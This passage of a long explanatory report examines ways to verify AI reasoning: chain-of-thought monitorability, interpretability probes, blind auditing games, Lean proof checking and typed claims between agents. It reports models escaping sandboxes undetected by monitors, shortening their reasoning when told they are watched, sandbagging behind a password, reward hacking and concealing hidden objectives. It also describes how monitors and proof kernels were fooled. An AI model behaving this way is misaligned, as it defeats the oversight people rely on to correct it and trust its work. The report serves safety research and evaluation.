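All three developers have acknowledged that monitoring is getting harder. Google DeepMind called Argon's monitorability "more challenging compared to past models", but still found its chain of thought legible, informative and free of spontaneous concealment. Anthropic has raised similar concerns, particularly about its Mythos models.

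OpenAI was the most explicit. It found that Astra's chain of thought was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card's finding that, at most output lengths, Astra was also significantly less monitorable when the monitor had the full context, including Astra's actions.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to avoid detection, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. This is somewhat reassuring, but in one test OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its chain of thought, without telling it to avoid detection, and Astra's chain of thought became much shorter.

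When a model has to reason at length in writing, a monitor can still see that reasoning. OpenAI gave Astra and Sol secret mathematics problems to solve during ordinary programming work, choosing ones that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Neither model could solve them without the monitor noticing. However, fewer and fewer problems require such lengthy written reasoning.

AISI also tested a monitor that saw only actions, using models that tried to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what they can reach. In the most weakly protected version, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, which the 45% figure excludes, so it escaped undetected in roughly one run in six. A newer model, which AISI calls DERWENT without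 naming its developer, reached 32%. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

These results may not carry over to ordinary use, because the models often suspected they were being tested. In one pre-launch test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

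### Which stages of development matter

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) measured how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they control the one they write. They also studied which parts of development affect each ability.

Models reasoned better without a chain of thought as the perplexity of their base model fell. A base model is what comes out of pretraining on large amounts of text, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts text. Some architectural changes also improved this reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could both increase controllability. The researchers expect models' chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as developers build more intelligent systems.

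The pretraining result seems the hardest to address, because the purpose of pretraining is better prediction. Developers have more choice about architecture and later stages of training.

The result for reinforcement learning seems to conflict with OpenAI's March study, in which the controllability of a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, fell more than tenfold during such training. The November study found only that reinforcement learning *can* increase controllability, so perhaps the effect depends on what the training rewards. Both measures are also proxies, as Pachocki and colleagues acknowledge. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, or can disguise the reasoning it writes, may not do so.

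### Five conditions for useful monitoring

A single monitorability score would be hard to interpret because it would cover so many properties. Davies and Bearman instead divide chain-of-thought monitoring into five conditions, each dependent on the ones before it, and choose something for developers to disclose about each.

For written reasoning to be informative, the model must first write a chain of thought and need it for complex reasoning. Davies and Bearman ask developers to give qualified outsiders access to raw traces and to relevant details of the model's architecture. Access to the traces alone would show whether they still exist, and the architectural details would help show whether the model does much of its reasoning outside them.

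The text must also be in readable human language. The indicator is a legibility score on the 0-to-4 scale that Emmons and colleagues used, assigned by an AI grader that the developer has calibrated against human ratings. Some reasoning is already becoming harder to read. In an October report on misbehaving agents, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" next to the agents' own reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the original.

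A readable trace must also be faithful. Since no single test detects every kind of unfaithfulness, Davies and Bearman want a set of tests: planting cues, removing or altering the trace, and rewording. They also want results from before and after post-training (the training that follows pretraining), so readers can see whether that stage made the traces less faithful.

Next, the monitor must catch harmful behaviour. Developers would disclose the proportion of harmful acts it misses in standard scenarios, and any important differences between the monitor they tested and the one they use in practice.

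Finally, reading the chain of thought must improve on watching the model's actions alone. The indicator is uplift, the improvement in a monitor's performance when it can also read the reasoning. If a monitor caught 60% of harmful acts from actions alone and 85% when it could also read the reasoning, the uplift would be 25 percentage points. Uplift could fall because the reasoning has become less informative or because monitors have become better at interpreting actions.

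Davies and Bearman chose these indicators from 21 candidates, which they scored for informativeness, practicality and how easily outsiders could verify them. Access to raw traces scored 22 out of 25. They call training pressure on the chain of thought the most documented cause of concealed reasoning, but it scored only 12 because it is commercially sensitive and outsiders cannot check it. The chosen indicators therefore mostly measure symptoms, and would show that a model's reasoning had become less faithful but not why.

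The framework is also about catching harmful behaviour. None of the five indicators measures whether reading a trace helps someone spot a wrong conclusion, which is what the drug regulator needs to know.

### What the three developers report

Davies and Bearman assessed the latest disclosures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, up to mid-October 2026, against their own five indicators. They gave each developer a "partial" mark for the first four and a "full" mark for uplift. The table shows how much the disclosures behind those marks vary. SHADE-Arena and LinuxArena are environments for testing whether monitors catch agents that carry out harmful tasks during ordinary work.

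| Indicator | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture (partial) | Would generally seek to share architectural details that are highly relevant to a risk assessment | Has not categorically confirmed reports about Astra's architecture | May grant access to raw traces for a specific assurance purpose |
| Legibility (partial) | Own measures | Own measures | Score in line with the proposed scale |
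| Faithfulness (partial) | "Unfaithful thinking" score from an automated audit | Own tests, with some declines for Astra | No systematic results in safety reports; separate research papers |
| Detection (partial) | Several adversarial datasets, SHADE-Arena, LinuxArena | Overall rates in ordinary conditions, separate scores in adversarial ones | LinuxArena, a version using an internal codebase, and planted temptations |
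| Uplift (full) | SHADE-Arena with and without access to reasoning | Every major release since GPT-5.4 Thinking | Monitors with actions only, reasoning only, and both |

Davies and Bearman argue that reporting the full set of indicators is feasible, since at least one developer has reported on each indicator. Their scores support a weaker claim, because no developer has fully disclosed any indicator outside uplift.

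Even the full disclosures don't allow a fair comparison between developers. They measure uplift with different tasks, conditions and metrics, so a bigger gain at one company may only mean that its test used actions that were harder to interpret. They also define legibility and faithfulness differently.

Astra's system card reports very different controllability results from two tests. OpenAI found that Astra controlled 60.9% of its chains of thought in one band of lengths, while AISI found that it followed the instruction in 93% of samples. If another developer announced a score of 75%, nobody could tell from these figures whether its model was better or worse than Astra at controlling its reasoning. Trends within one developer's results are more informative, as long as the developer keeps the test the same.

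Another weakness of monitorability scores is that a model might affect its own score if it could recognise the test. When OpenAI asked Astra to be harder to monitor, the monitor caught less of the model's cheating on programming tasks. The same request made little difference with Sol, and asking Astra to be easier to monitor had no clear effect.

### Who may see the raw traces

Outsiders need the raw traces to reproduce a developer's scores for legibility, faithfulness, detection or uplift. Developers have reasons to withhold them, such as the risk that rivals will train on them. Davies and Bearman therefore propose giving access only to qualified parties: evaluators working inside the company, independent verification organisations, governments and accredited researchers. They also want developers to publish the conditions of access.

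In early 2026, METR, a non-profit evaluator, ran a pilot risk assessment in which the participating developers shared internal models and their raw chains of thought under agreed terms. Google DeepMind has said that it may provide raw traces if this is proportionate to a specific assurance objective, which leaves the company to decide what is proportionate. Anthropic, in its statement about sharing architectural details, warns that such details carry a high risk of accidental leaks.

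Some models' reasoning has been more accessible to outsiders. For its 2025 comparison, OpenAI could use the full chains of thought of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a small DeepSeek model and Kimi K2 Thinking.

The restricted arrangements are meant for people who assess a model's risks. A drug regulator that wanted the reasoning trace behind one liver-safety analysis would probably have to negotiate for it, and might then need permission to show it to an assistant made by one of developer A's competitors.

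### Whether developers can slow the decline

Developers could avoid some of this loss. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match the capabilities of a larger one that reasons briefly, and its reasoning is easier to monitor, but it costs more to run. The study predates Astra, so it would be worth repeating with models that can do more of their reasoning without writing it out.

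Training models to write less doesn't necessarily make them harder to monitor, though Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that it made one model clearly harder to monitor on medical questions. Anthropic's results are a little more encouraging. In its audits, it consistently finds some unfaithful thinking, but less in its more powerful models.

Developers could also reward informative reasoning during post-training. The experts AISI interviewed for its May report discussed ways to train models to be more honest and forthcoming, including "confessions", in which a model admits what it has done. Many thought that, with enough effort, such training could become central to oversight as models stop needing to write down their reasoning. Most of these methods are at an early stage, and the experts disagreed about whether the training would still work after models were deployed.

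Davies and Bearman warn that penalising certain content in a model's chain of thought can teach the model to hide its intentions without changing its behaviour. Rewarding reasoning that *looks* informative could fail similarly, by producing text that satisfies the grader. OpenAI has committed to not applying such pressure directly to the chains of thought of its frontier models. Training a model to give a separate confession seems to fit that commitment better, since it could leave the chain of thought alone.

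Other proposals concern architecture. Davies and Bearman describe one by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, under which developers would report the longest computation a model can carry out without readable intermediate steps, and outsiders would verify the figure. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan at Google DeepMind would go further and require developers to show that any move away from chains of thought does not make a model harder to monitor. Disclosure alone did not stop OpenAI from releasing Astra, even after the decline it reported drew heavy public criticism.

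## Looking inside a model to check its reasoning

If A's model can judge the four patients' enzyme readings without writing out its working, even the raw trace won't show the regulator's assistant how the model reached its judgment. But the model still does the working as calculation, which anyone who runs it can record. For each token, the model builds a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, and revises it layer by layer before predicting what comes next. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to brain activity because they carry information about what the model is working on, but people can't easily decode them.

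### Probes, dictionaries and translated activations

A probe, the tool that takes the least compute, is a yes-or-no test on an activation. To build a probe for deception, researchers collect passages in which a model is honest or deceptive, run the model on all of them, and save the activations at one layer. They then fit a weight to each number in the activation, so that the weighted sum is high for deceptive passages and low for honest ones. The probe calculates this sum for new text and flags the text if the sum exceeds a chosen threshold. The interpretability company Goodfire built probes of this kind for reward hacking, in which a model games its scoring instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies the behaviour.

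A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of examples. If the deceptive passages are also more convoluted, the probe may partly be detecting convoluted prose.

A sparse feature dictionary needs no labelled examples. Researchers train a small network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each activation *h* as a weighted sum of entries from a large dictionary:

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

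Each *d* is a fixed list of numbers as long as *h*. Training pushes most of the weights *f* to zero, so only a few entries are active at once. A person or another model reads the passages that activate an entry most strongly and gives it a label, such as "chocolate in recipes". *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the labelling can be difficult and that dictionaries have unpredictable gaps.

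Their own tool writes sentences instead. It starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a single activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The researchers first train both copies on summaries of ordinary text, then use reinforcement learning to reward descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. They measure accuracy as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

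FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that always guessed the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The tools reached 0.3 to 0.4 after training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

A description must carry information about the activation to allow a good reconstruction, but training doesn't reward it for being true or even readable. The two copies could therefore have developed a private code. The researchers found little sign of one, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly.

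False details are a bigger problem. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were right more often than specifics, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but they have no equivalent way to check claims about what the model was thinking, which are the ones a relying party cares about.

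### Testing an explanation by intervening

Researchers can test such a claim by changing the model's activations and checking whether the output changes as the claim predicts. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the description of its activations already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description to replace the rabbit with a mouse, changing related words such as "carrot" as well, and ran both descriptions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activations at that point. If the model was planning its rhyme there, the second line should have changed, and it did in about half the attempts, in one case ending with "a ferocious mouse".

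That edit contained the word "mouse", so it might just have made the word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. When asked for a random odd number, Opus 4.6 always gave one. When its instructions also included a line of code that rewarded even numbers, it nearly always gave an even number. It never mentioned the reward, though the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and altered the activations to match, at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers far more often. A random change to the activations had less effect.

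The assistant could ask for a similar test of the liver analysis. If A's model discounted one patient's enzymes because he drinks heavily, removing the information about his drinking from its activations should make it rate the drug as more of a concern. If its verdict doesn't change, the result is hard to interpret, because the explanation could be wrong or the edit could have missed the layer where the information mattered. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes early work on this problem, which suggests that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing it will alter behaviour.

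When researchers can't observe the right answer, they can change the circumstances and see whether the tool's readings change too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a model's suspicion that it was being tested. The tool's descriptions indicated suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never stated any. When the researchers rewrote prompts to look more like real requests, the readings fell or stayed the same. They warn that a reading of 20% doesn't mean the model suspects a test 20% of the time. On one evaluation, the tool detected less suspicion than the model had openly written.

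*Would this change your answer?* (2026) scores each tool by how much it improves an AI agent's predictions of a model's behaviour in counterfactual experiments. Mayne and colleagues scored explanations in a similar way.

### Blind auditing exercises

In an auditing game, one group plants a property in a model and another has to find it without knowing what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, the automatic scorers used in training, and to conceal this. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned from invented research papers that reward models give such recipes higher scores. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, the quickest in 90 minutes. Those three had the model's weights and training data,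 while the fourth could only send it prompts and read its replies.

Success depended heavily on the training data. In later experiments, AI agents succeeded at the same task with a feature dictionary fitted to the data that had created the problem, and failed with one fitted to other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with their translation tool could identify the root cause without any training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the tool's descriptions of the model's activations referred to this as a known reward-model bias. The tool also raised the success rate of agents that could search all of the training data. It did not help agents that could search only the pretraining documents, where they often found the invented papers almost at once. It also did not help agents find significantly more of the individual quirks.

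The UK AI Security Institute's game was harder, because the team that prepared the models also tried to make those that weren't sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) look as if they were. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two sandbagged on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

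An investigating team of three or four people spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and applying deception probes. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three innocent models. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the double negatives also triggered them, and the team couldn't tell which detections were real.

The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, the same score it would have got by labelling every model a sandbagger without investigating. Retraining was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Retraining on a single correct worked example restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging. That might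 be enough for a regulator that only needed A's model to perform at its full ability.

With five models and one team, the game can't give reliable error rates. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran many more trials in *AuditBench* by replacing the human investigators with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and secret political loyalties, in four models each, and trained all 56 models not to confess. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per run. A run succeeded if any guess was correct, which is a generous standard.

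With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which did not look inside the model, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text. Tools that used activations helped somewhat on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. When those models had received the milder training against confession, the average success rate was 46.9% with these tools and 40.2% with conversation alone. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Feature dictionaries gave little benefit on any type of model. Pushing the activations towards "honesty" reduced overall success to 22.3%.

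Some of these failures came from the agent. Tools that produced accurate clues in separate tests often didn't help, because the agent rarely used them, couldn't separate the clues from the noise, or drew no hypothesis from them. Haiku 4.5 is a small model by late-2026 standards, and a stronger agent might do better with the same tools. But human reviewers are still useful. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* summarises a pre-deployment audit that caught overt saboteurs only with manual review of transcripts, while automated agents alone missed subtle sabotage.

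All of these games rely on planted faults. *Would this change your answer?* notes that results can vary greatly with how the fault was trained in, and that nobody knows how well they carry over to faults that arise naturally.

### Anthropic's change of direction

Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. The team now gives priority to research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a pivot from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly.

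Lindsey gives the decline of written reasoning as one motive, noting that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without reasoning in its chain of thought. Another motive is the growing number of incidents in which models have attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, because investigators need to know what the model was responding to when it acted.

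According to Lindsey, monitors that read activations can already help catch problems that text-only monitors might miss, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. That seems consistent with the auditing games, where the tools were often useful for suggesting what might be wrong but were poor evidence that it was. In its audit of Opus 4.6, for instance, Anthropic investigated why an early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. Researchers then found much stronger evidence in training examples whose prompts had been translated but whose answers had not.

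### Using the tools on a rival's model

Anthropic was examining its own model, but the regulator's assistant comes from developer B and would need developer A's cooperation to examine A's model. If A handed over the weights, B could build its own tools, but A would be giving a competitor its main asset. Sharing a translation tool instead would have the same problem, because its verbaliser is a retrained copy of the model. A could run the tools privately and report the results, but the regulator would again have to take A's word.

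It would also have to trust A's choices in building the tool. On the model with the hidden objective, a translation tool fitted just before the middle layer produced descriptions that mentioned reward-model bias. Descriptions from one fitted two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual quirks but not the idea that connected them. A could pick the wrong layer by accident, or dishonestly try several and report only the cleanest result. A could also train the model to confuse the tools. In a game that Taylor and colleagues say represents a malicious developer trying to fool evaluators, the developer won.

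A simpler method, which leaves fewer of these choices, is to use a model's own neurons, its individual computing units. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this with no extra training in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Comparing a retrained model's neurons with those of the original also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. An outsider could repeat that comparison without trusting anyone's dictionary or probe, but would need both models' weights.

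B's task would be easier if it could fit a tool to its own model and apply it to A's. Some evidence suggests that different models organise information in similar ways. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues compared which items models treat as similar, and found that language models and image models agreed more as the language models became more capable. But the agreement score reached only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the researchers left open whether that was a lot or a little.

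Even if two models shared an organisation, their lists of numbers wouldn't be interchangeable, so someone would have to learn a mapping between them before a probe fitted to one model could be run on the other. Oozeer and colleagues learned such mappings in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025), using open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used the mappings to transfer changes to activations that made a model refuse harmful requests or stop responding to a planted trigger. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists a related method from 2024 called the crosscoder, which is a feature dictionary designed to find consistent features across layers and even across models.

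Both methods are fitted to activations from each model involved, so they would save B some work, but B would still need access to A's model. The transfer results are also about refusals and planted triggers, which are much easier to define than sound judgement about a liver enzyme. Even a faithful reading of A's activations would only show what the model took into account. The assistant would still have to work out whether the trial ran long enough for liver damage to appear.

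## Proofs and claims that a machine can check

An institution or AI system can check some reasoning without knowing anything about the model that produced it. Mathematicians check proofs with proof assistants, which are programs that test every step against the rules of logic. In 2026, AI systems used one of these programs, Lean, to write proofs larger than any a human team had attempted.

### How Lean checks a proof

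A formal proof, as Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it, is one that has survived an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics. This short example is adapted from the encyclopaedia article *Lean (proof assistant)*:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun ⟨hP, hQ⟩ => ⟨hQ, hP⟩
```

The first line is the statement that for any two propositions P and Q, if "P and Q" is true, then so is "Q and P". The second line is the proof term, a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. Lean treats a statement as a type, like "whole number" or "text" in ordinary programming, and a proof as a value of that type. To check a proof, Lean works out the type of the term and compares it with the statement. If the second line returned ⟨hP, hQ⟩, that pair would have the type "P and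 Q", and Lean would reject the proof.

Most proof terms are too long to write by hand, so authors give Lean higher-level commands, called tactics, and Lean builds the term. A small program called the kernel then checks the finished term from scratch. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* points out that the system's soundness therefore doesn't depend on the tactics. A faulty tactic may produce a bad term, but the kernel should reject it.

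If a proof term has the right type, the theorem follows from the axioms, whether the term came from a rival's model, a dishonest model or random typing. It doesn't matter whether the model's chain of thought was faithful, or whether it had one. The recipient can export the term and check it on a separate machine without understanding it.

### Proofs too long to read

In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published the first correct proof in 1995, after a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took a year to repair. Anthropic reports that its agents took 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, over five times as much as Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. People supplied the one-line statement of the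 theorem and occasional comments on priorities.

The agents made mistakes throughout. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* includes a passage from the last evening in which one agent, after another agent objected, realised it had approved a false lemma. Errors like this slowed the work, but they could not get into the finished proof, because the kernel would have rejected any attempt to prove the lemma.

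Nobody could referee the result by reading it. The agents' comments are gone, and about two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word. In the terms used earlier, the proof is highly verifiable and barely legible. Checking it with a clean build takes nearly six hours on 96 processor cores. Kevin Buzzard, the Imperial College mathematician whom Anthropic asked to look at the proof, ran out of memory and had to borrow a machine from Anthropic. A relying party that trusted Anthropic less would rent a machine instead.

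Axiom Math took on an even larger project, the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean.

The translation turned up errors in the published arguments. Most were misprints, wrong table entries or missing hypotheses, but Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) counts 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record that its team had to resolve. The most substantial error was in the published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) describes that proof as wrong but the theorem as true, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin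 and colleagues, proves the theorem a different way. Group theorists had relied on this literature for decades, so this is strong evidence that a machine check catches errors expert readers miss.

Theoretical computer science was late to adopt formal proof. In September the blog Computational Complexity (2026) suggested this was because formal proofs in the field are probably many times longer than the human versions. The following month OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the result came with a Lean proof. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

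When two rivals reach the same answer, their agreement is some evidence that both are right, provided they don't share the same mistakes. The agreement hardly matters here, because Anthropic's researchers could run OpenAI's Lean proof themselves. They would have had the same reason to believe it if their own model had found nothing.

### Whether the formal statement is the right one

The kernel checks that a proof matches its statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example. Suppose someone writes Fermat's Last Theorem as "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ". Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

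This slip does little harm, since nobody will prove the false version. A mistranslation that makes the theorem *easier* to prove is worse. If someone accidentally adds a condition that no number meets, the statement becomes trivially true because it applies to no numbers, and the kernel will accept a proof of it.

The formal theorem may also be a smaller one than the reader expects. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Of the 290 theorems that had code, Xena found that in about 38 cases, or 13%, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, though a reader who heard only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily get the wrong idea. (OpenAI has retracted three of the papers over a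 sign error. None of the three had Lean code.)

Long definitions make the problem harder. The statement of the classification theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the trickiest ones carefully. Xena calls Axiom's proof itself the best evidence that they are right.

The proof checks the definitions in only one direction. If the agents had defined one of the 26 exceptional groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and they could not have proved it. But if a definition let in too many groups, the theorem would be easier to prove, and only someone reading the definitions would notice.

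Anthropic's team used several methods to catch such errors. Before agents worked on an intermediate statement, other agents usually tested whether it was true, in one case by computing an example that a reviewer had only argued about. For the final theorem, the team derived Mathlib's version of Fermat's Last Theorem from its own. It also ran comparator, a tool that confirms that the theorem in a finished proof exactly matches the one in a separate reference file, so a person needs to read only the reference file.

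These methods suit Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement fits on one line. But a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines that Mathlib doesn't yet contain and that someone has to read.

There is no good estimate of how often theorems are mistranslated. The 13% figure counts only missing theorems. Xena sees no reason to expect failures among the rest of OpenAI's Lean statements, but notes that nobody has yet tested them systematically.

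### Axioms, kernels and the software around them

Even if the statement is right, a recipient still relies on the axioms behind the proof. Most Lean proofs use the same three axioms, and a single command lists the ones a given theorem depends on. The list also shows whether the theorem depends on "sorry", a placeholder that lets an author skip a proof.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why a recipient should run that command. The security company found a text-handling function that gave different results depending on how Lean ran it. When asked for one character at an extremely distant position, the function returned nothing according to its logical definition, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Combining the two results gave a contradiction, from which anything can be proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.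 Lean displayed its usual tick marks. The kernel was sound, and the axiom list exposed the problem because it contained a fourth axiom that amounted to trusting the compiler.

A bug in the kernel is more serious because the axiom list can look normal. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd. The official kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey had written in another programming language and that should have served as a safeguard.

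De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the two kernels had unrelated bugs. The official kernel skipped a check in one place. Nanoda made that check but missed a different one. The proof got past both kernels because it contained an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted, in the place the official kernel didn't check. Bailey's nanoda project had fixed its bug a week earlier, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof.

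A second kernel protects well against accidental errors, because two programmers rarely make the same mistake in the same place. It protects less well against someone who can search for a flaw in each kernel and combine the two.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) said he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's main kernel. Such cases appeared within weeks. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe flaws that OpenAI's internal models found in the official kernel in August. Nanoda rejected two false proofs built on one of these flaws but accepted a false proof built on another. A checker's code also has to be independent of the kernel's. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the July bug because its author had derived it from the official kernel's code.

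Lean's developers have since turned to kernels that come with their own proof of correctness. Claude models wrote the first, con-leche, under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner. Its proof shows that everything it accepts is consistent if ordinary set theory is. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, says this rules out programming mistakes in the kernel but not in the compiler that turns it into a running program. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. A false proof would now probably have to exploit matching faults in two unrelated compilers.

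*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that when a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, people who rushed to check it used con-leche. Breitner also says he has yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to. Lean now runs a public test of 36 checkers on 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel and nanoda reject all 97, but the test can include only the kinds of attack that somebody has already thought of.

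The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* asks whether the build process compiles the file containing the main theorem, because a build that skips that file can succeed without checking the theorem.

### Verified software

Con-leche shows that the method also works for programs. It specifies what a correct checker must do and proves that its code does this for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tries. The proven checker is still fast enough to check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

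Someone must still be able to state precisely what the program should do. This is unusually easy for a kernel, because "accept only valid proofs" has an exact meaning. "Identify patients at risk of liver damage" is not an exact requirement, so a developer could verify the software that computes a risk score without showing that the score identifies those patients reliably.

### Claims with a form a machine can check

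Most reasoning that AI systems exchange is far from formal proof, but a sender can still put some of its claims in a fixed format that the recipient can test against data. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, tried this with two agents running on GPT-4.1. A Trader proposed financial positions, and a Risk Manager approved or rejected them. The Trader could send about a sentence of explanation with each proposal, along with up to four typed claims: its intent, whether the risk was within the limit, whether its exposure to price movements was within bounds, and its confidence. The Risk Manager audited some proposals at random by comparing claims with the truth.

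The researchers looked mainly at borderline proposals that complied with the rules. With typed claims, the Risk Manager approved more than 96% of them. Without claims, it approved about 9% when it made no audits and none when it audited everything. The approval rate for proposals that broke the rules stayed at about 1% or below.

The gap is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had instructed the Risk Manager to reject unclear proposals that lacked typed claims. Approval was also just as high when the Risk Manager never audited a claim. The study didn't test a Trader that sent only an ordinary written explanation, so it can't show that the typed format was what helped, as the researchers acknowledge.

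Their theory of deterrence is more useful. Let V be the Trader's gain from getting a bad proposal approved, L its loss if caught, and p the chance of getting caught. If honest and misleading claims cost the same to write, lying doesn't pay when

p ≥ V / (V + L)

The Risk Manager must catch at least a third of lies when V = 1 and L = 2, and at least two-thirds when V = 2 and L = 1.

In the experiment that raised the temptation to those second values, the Risk Manager audited only 30% of proposals, so it could not have caught as many as two-thirds of lies. By the researchers' formula, the Trader should have lied freely. But bad approvals came to only 0.4%, which Bańka and Chudziak credit to the audits. It seems more likely that GPT-4.1 didn't lie whenever it stood to gain, as they assume it would, or that the Risk Manager's other rules kept bad approvals low.

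The result for single-claim audits has a similar problem. Checking one random claim kept bad approvals about as low as checking all four (0.6% against 1.0%), but the single-claim audits never found a fault, so they can't have stopped any bad proposals directly. The audits also had perfect access to the truth. A regulator would need to know how the scheme performs when the sender actually tries to cheat and the evidence is late or incomplete.

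### Turning an argument into a graph

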